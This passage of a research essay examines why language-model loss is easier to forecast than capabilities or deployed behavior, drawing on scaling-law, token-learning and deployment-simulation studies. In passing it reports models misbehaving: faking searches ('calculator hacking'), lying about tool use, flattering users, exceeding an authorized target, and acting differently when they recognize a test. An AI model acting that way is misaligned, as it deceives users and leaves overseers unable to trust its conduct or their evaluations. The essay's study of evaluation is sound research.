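Wang and colleagues report how well the same forecaster predicted both loss and capabilities. Without records, Opus 5 did only slightly better on loss, with an average correlation of 0.54 on the two loss tasks and 0.46 on mathematics and programming. With records, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.66, which widened the gap. This suggests that much of the advantage of loss appears only once the forecaster has had feedback.

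However, the two kinds of task did not receive equal feedback. Only 34 past results were available for the programming forecasts. A likely reason is that each reinforcement-learning experiment used about 400 hours of processor time, compared with about 18 for a small pretraining run. Benchmark scores are also noisier than loss, which lowers the correlation that even a perfect forecaster could reach. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues would have needed to provide the same number of past results for each task and repeat the experiments to measure the noise.

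Their tasks did not include behavior. The nearest comparison is Hunter and colleagues' result, in which a newer Claude model reached at most about 0.35 without records. That is lower than all the figures for loss and capabilities, as the predictability gradient would suggest, but the two teams chose their experiments differently. Whatever the experiments measure, a set that mixes very good and very bad ideas is easier to rank than one in which most effects are small.

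There isn't even a rough comparison of this kind for human experts. No published study has asked the same researchers to predict loss, capabilities and behavior with equal information, equally difficult questions and the same scoring. The specialists who did no better than chance on benchmark comparisons weren't asked to forecast a loss curve, and the researchers surprised by emergent misalignment weren't asked to choose between two training methods. There is good evidence for the gradient in what formulas and tests can predict, but applying it to expert intuition is still largely an inference.

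## Whether feedback or something else explains the differences in predictability

Researchers forecast pretraining loss better than deployed behavior, and they also get much better feedback on it. But feedback may not be the reason, because loss has other advantages. It is an average over millions of tokens, it is the quantity that pretraining reduces, and the test text stays the same regardless of who trains the model or on what data. Behavior after release usually has none of these advantages. To separate the possible causes, researchers need cases where some are present without the others, such as a quantity that they measure constantly but do not average.

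### The circularity objection

Kahneman and Klein's first condition, a high-validity environment, can look circular. If the only sign of high validity is that somebody predicts well, then validity can't explain why they predict well. Kahneman and Klein come close to this circularity when they take the failure of Tetlock's political forecasters as evidence that the task was impossible. The inference was also too quick, because crude statistical extrapolation did better than those experts, so the outcomes must have had some pattern. The lens model has a milder form of the same circularity, since its measure of environmental predictability is the accuracy of a fitted formula.

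One way to test how regular a process is, without needing any forecasts, is to run it again and see whether the same thing happens. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, each time with different starting parameters and a different order of text. They saved 222 copies of the model during each run and measured the loss of every copy on the same million unseen tokens. The correlation between runs was 0.98 for the final loss on a token, 0.84 for the point in training at which the model learned the token, and 0.65 for the size of the late fluctuations in its loss.

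These correlations limit how well anyone could predict a new run from its recipe. Suppose each run's results combine a part shared by all runs and a part due to chance. If two runs correlate at r, even a perfect forecast of the shared part will correlate with a new run at only √r. This limit is 0.99 for a token's final loss, 0.92 for when the model learns it, and 0.81 for the late fluctuations.

An outcome can be reproducible and still be impossible to learn to predict by watching. A computer's random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, but nobody who watches the numbers can guess the next one. A judge also needs cues that are visible beforehand. Chang and colleagues found several such cues. The models learned common words earlier than rare ones, predicted them more steadily and were less likely to get worse at them later.

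The equivalent test for behavior is to put the same model, or a similar one, in the same situation again. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single reply may not repeat, but the rate of a behavior over many replies can. By this standard, the side effects in Hunter and colleagues' training experiments were regular, because models tended to share them, even though Claude Opus 5.5 failed to predict most of the pattern.

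With an independent measure, researchers could find that the validity condition is false, for example if experts with good feedback predicted highly reproducible outcomes no better than barely reproducible ones.

### Loss on single tokens

A program calculates the average loss from the loss on each token, so it measures both equally often, promptly and exactly. If that kind of feedback were enough to make loss predictable, the loss on a single token would be as easy to forecast as the average.

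The loss on individual tokens is much harder to predict than the total loss. Chang and colleagues found that it often rose or fell suddenly while the total declined smoothly. In one of their examples, the models had to finish the name of a software tool, "fastlane," and got worse at it for part of the training.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, explain how such jumps can add up to a smooth curve. They carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of up to about 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each test token:

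ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here t is the point in training and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Δ is the total fall in the token's loss, λ is how sudden the fall is, and τ is the learning time, when the fall is half complete. A typical token's loss stays on a high plateau, drops within a fairly short period and then stays on a lower plateau. The drops have much the same shape whether they come early or late, so tokens differ mainly in their learning times. Models learn many tokens early and progressively fewer later. The learning times roughly follow a power law, and Wang, Yang and colleagues could use their distribution to reconstruct the rate at which total loss fell.

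Suppose a test text has a million tokens and the loss on each one drops by 2 nats when the model learns it. If the model learns 50,000 of them during the next stage of training, the average loss falls by 0.1 nats. A forecaster can predict this drop knowing only how many tokens the model will learn. To predict the loss on a particular token, the forecaster has to know whether it is among the 50,000, and will be off by 2 nats if wrong.

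A reliable scaling law requires a stable distribution of learning times as well as averaging over many tokens. If a model learned almost nothing for a while and then learned many tokens at once, the average would bend sharply no matter how many tokens it included. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the stable distribution comes from language itself, in which simple patterns are common and complicated ones are rare.

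Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that the curves for individual tokens do not follow power laws, whereas *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a study of OLMo-2 models, reports that power laws fit a substantial fraction of them well. Even in that study, the familiar scaling law appeared only after averaging over enough tokens, and the fit improved rapidly as the average included more tokens.

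A single token's learning curve is hard to extrapolate, but it can sometimes be predicted from an earlier run. Chang and colleagues compared each token's learning curve with curves from another run, and the curve for the same token was typically a closer match than 99.93% of the curves for other tokens. A researcher who has the full record of one run can therefore anticipate many of the sudden drops in the next, if the recipe is the same. The first half of the current run usually isn't enough to anticipate them, however often the program measures the loss. Feedback helps a great deal here, but only when it comes from a completed run of the same kind.

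Averaging the loss also discards information that forecasters may need for other purposes, since two models can have the same average loss after learning to predict different tokens. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that this is one reason loss is a poor guide to performance on individual tasks. They propose a neural network that forecasts task performance, because they think no simple family of formulas can describe all the ways scores change.

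Kahneman and Klein could accept all of this. Averaging may help make an environment regular, which is their first condition for skilled intuition. If so, it is an alternative only to their second condition, the chance to learn from feedback, as an explanation of the differences in predictability. The token results are evidence against the narrower claim that loss is predictable mainly because researchers measure it so often and so exactly.

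### Combined capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly averages across benchmarks, and Epoch AI calculates it from existing scores. Thirteen models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, and their scores lie close to a straight line that rises 14 points a year. The average distance from the line is about 0.9 points, or three weeks of progress, and the largest is 2.2 points.

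Part of this smoothness comes from the choice of models. The line includes a model only if it beat every earlier one, so it leaves out disappointing releases. Epoch AI also fitted the line to these same 13 scores, which makes them look more predictable than they were at the time.

The index averages scores, but it also improves feedback by putting old and new benchmarks on one scale, which gives forecasters a record that continues after a benchmark saturates. Averaging and better feedback would each make the index easier to forecast, so it is weaker evidence for averaging than single tokens are.

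Averaging works well only when the errors are unrelated. If a forecaster's errors on n benchmarks each have a standard deviation of s, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then the error in the average has a standard deviation of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging over 50 benchmarks shrinks a typical error of 10 points to 1.4 if the errors are unrelated. If the errors are correlated at 0.3, it shrinks only to 5.6, and adding more benchmarks could not bring it below 5.5.

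Reasoning models changed many scores at once. The best models without reasoning had improved by only about 6 points a year on the index. Extending their trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have avoided this error by averaging more benchmarks or testing the existing models more often. OpenAI's pretraining loss, an even broader average, also had a trend break in 2026.

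Epoch AI tested for such breaks by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and using them to predict later ones. Fitting one line to models without reasoning and another to reasoning models worked best overall for its index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The second line rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remained uncertain. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, but it could have missed one because the data covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

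Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are convenient for reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. A change in the tests may also have contributed to the break. If the harder benchmarks added to the index at about that time favored step-by-step reasoning, the index would have risen faster even if progress on other tasks had continued at the same rate.

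Using data available on September 1, 2026, Epoch AI forecast that the newer trend would reach 168.0 on November 12, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. That score is about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. It could be the start of another break, but one such result is weak evidence, since outcomes should fall outside a correct 90% interval one time in ten.

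### Large samples of rare behavior

If behavior is hard to predict mainly because feedback is sparse, much larger samples should help a great deal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures among tens of thousands of requests from tests with at most 1,000. They estimated each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than only recording whether it produced one. This probability shows how close the model is to complying, even if a request produces a harmful answer only once in 1,000 tries.

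The method extrapolates the trend among the most dangerous requests. Suppose that the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will reach about 3.1 at 10,000 requests and 2.0 at 100,000, which means the worst request would succeed about 5% and 13% of the time, respectively. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test.

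Researchers tested several Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Their predicted probability for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. That is useful for a warning, but far less accurate than a good forecast of loss.

Jones and colleagues also predicted how common requests above a chosen danger level would be. Their average forecast was off by a factor of about 7 when they tested 100 requests and about 6 when they tested 1,000. The extra data made little difference, but the comparison is not quite fair. They made forecasts only when dangerous requests were too rare to expect in the test, so with larger tests they were predicting rarer behavior.

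The choice of formula mattered far more than the number of requests. For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to a transformed version of all the probabilities, including those of ordinary requests. This method's forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 requests and about 11,000 with 1,000. Extra data from ordinary requests did not help it predict how extreme ones behave.

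Averaging forecasts from many random sets of requests roughly halved the better method's error on the logarithmic scale. But each average used many more requests than a single forecast, so the improvement could come from averaging, extra data or both.

In all these experiments, the model stayed the same and the later requests came from the same source as the tested ones, so Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking for different things. Large samples can help a developer estimate how often a known model fails in a known setting, but when a developer is about to release a new model, both the model and the setting may change.

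### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to forecast that kind of change with a method it calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had the new model write another. An AI grader then counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of bad behavior. After release, the team ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models.

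OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of how often a behavior would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7. When the rate of a behavior changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted whether it would go up or down in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7.

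However, a much simpler forecast did about as well overall. It assumed that the new model would behave badly as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed a lot, but nobody knows before release which ones those will be. The correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates is also less impressive than it looks, because some behaviors are always far more common than others.

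The largest error was in predicting a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

Feedback helped the team find out why. They had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release and compared the results with its original replies. Since the model and the users' messages were the same, any consistent difference had to come from the simulation. This difference caused most of the large errors. Without the error from the simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspected a technical difference between the test system and the real product, and has since corrected it. Feedback revealed a specific mistake here, but the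 reported forecasts don't show how much the correction improved the next prediction.

Some of what remained was real change in how people used the model. The rate of a behavior often varied more from week to week within a single release than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period, and they now think the most recent ones might have been a better guide.

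Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, held the amount of testing fixed while its relevance varied. They replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with five newer OpenAI models. The rates they measured were usually within a factor of 11 of those in current use. For six agent-related behaviors, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. These behaviors were tested on just as many conversations, but old chats contain few of the situations that produce them. They may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, since one of them, calculator hacking, was also difficult to predict from recent conversations.

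Sheahan and Carroll's results also offer some support for averaging. They ranked 11 models from several companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies. The ranking almost matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, with a rank correlation of 0.97. When they ranked OpenAI's models by one behavior at a time and compared the order with real use, the average correlation was only 0.57. But the first comparison was between two sets of tests, not between a test and real use, so averaging may not explain the whole difference. Both overall rankings may also reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, and if so they would be of little use for judging rare and dangerous actions.

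OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Precise scores for the wrong target

A developer can have abundant, fast and exact feedback on something other than what it wants to know. Preference leaderboards are a familiar example. Visitors to a website ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, usually with a formula such as

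P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the models' ratings. With 10,000 votes between two evenly matched models, the standard error of the rating difference is only about 3.5 points.

Suppose voters like confident answers with neat headings, and this style adds 20 points to a model's score. A million more votes would measure the model's popularity more precisely, but the score would still include those 20 points.

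Reward models can cause the same problem on a larger scale. A reward model is a separate AI model that scores answers, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers. During reinforcement learning, it may score millions of answers, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. The reward model scores answers quickly and consistently, but it also makes the same errors repeatedly.

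Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 points above average. The answer's true quality will be only about 1.8 points above average, because half of the apparent gain is error. Scoring the same answers again would give the same result. Training can make the problem worse by finding kinds of answers with especially large errors.

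In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to the company, the new training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The update did well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The testers' intuition was right, and a large amount of fast feedback was misleading. This one success doesn't show that the testers were skilled, though, because nobody has reported how often such hunches were wrong.

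Collecting more feedback on behavior therefore won't necessarily make the important behavior easier to predict. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein, whose conditions explain how people learn to predict the outcomes they see.

### Targets that react

Unlike a weather forecast, which does not change the weather, a test of an AI model often changes the next model, because the developer tries to fix any problems found. The tested model may also act differently if it recognizes the test.

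After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the released product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. As with the newer models in UK AISI's exercises, better conduct may explain only part of the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for Astra that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests can show.

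The result also makes the test less useful for learning. If the next model scores 0% too, a forecast of 0% will be right but won't help anyone decide which of the two models is safer in new situations. In this way, developers can make a score very easy to predict without making behavior more predictable.

More results may not help, because they do not come from one stable environment. Suppose a team tests ten successive models and fixes the failures it finds each time. Each fix may change the relationship between the test and real use, so what the team learned from the first five models could be wrong for the sixth. In lens model terms, the right weight for a cue changes while the judge is learning it.

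Optimizing against a measure doesn't always spoil it. OpenAI paused internal use of one of its long-running models after several incidents and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that improving results on those tests also led to safer behavior in real use. The company made other changes too, such as monitoring whole sequences of actions, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a test built from real failures probably resembles real use more than one built from imagined failures.

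Loss is an even clearer exception. Every step of pretraining is meant to reduce it, yet it has stayed predictable and useful. Memorizing the training text does little to lower loss on held-out text. More importantly, loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is what pretraining teaches it to do. A behavior test, by contrast, stands in for a much wider range of situations, so a model can improve on the test without improving in those situations.

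Even loss depends on what developers do. Wang, Yang and colleagues used their learning times to select training text with many tokens that a model was about to learn. When they gave this text more weight, the test loss fell about 11% faster, so the loss curve from the old training mixture would have been a poor forecast for the new one.

Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with almost all of the traditional tests. But replaying does not prevent developers from training models to do well on the replayed conversations. If they begin to do so, the forecasts may become less accurate, and OpenAI would have to keep comparing the forecasts with new conversations to find out.

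### Four changes that would separate the explanations

Feedback, averaging and the choice of target probably all contribute to the differences in predictability. The three explanations imply different results if researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Change | If feedback matters most | If averaging matters most | If poor or reactive targets matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure behavior more often | Forecasts of each behavior improve steadily as results accumulate | Estimates of current rates improve, but changes in a single behavior remain hard to forecast | Forecasts of test scores improve much more than forecasts of real use |
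| Average many behaviors | Forecasts improve little, because researchers have no new outcomes to learn from | Forecasts of the average improve clearly, except when many behaviors change together | The average becomes easier to forecast but may still miss the behaviors that matter |
| Split loss into parts | Forecasts of the parts are about as good as forecasts of the total, because researchers measure both equally often | Forecasts get worse as the parts get smaller | Forecasts change little, because the test text does not react |
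| Optimize against the measure | Forecasts stay good as long as the results keep coming | Forecasts of broad averages hold up better than forecasts of single behaviors | Scores improve and may become easier to forecast, while real behavior becomes harder to infer from them |
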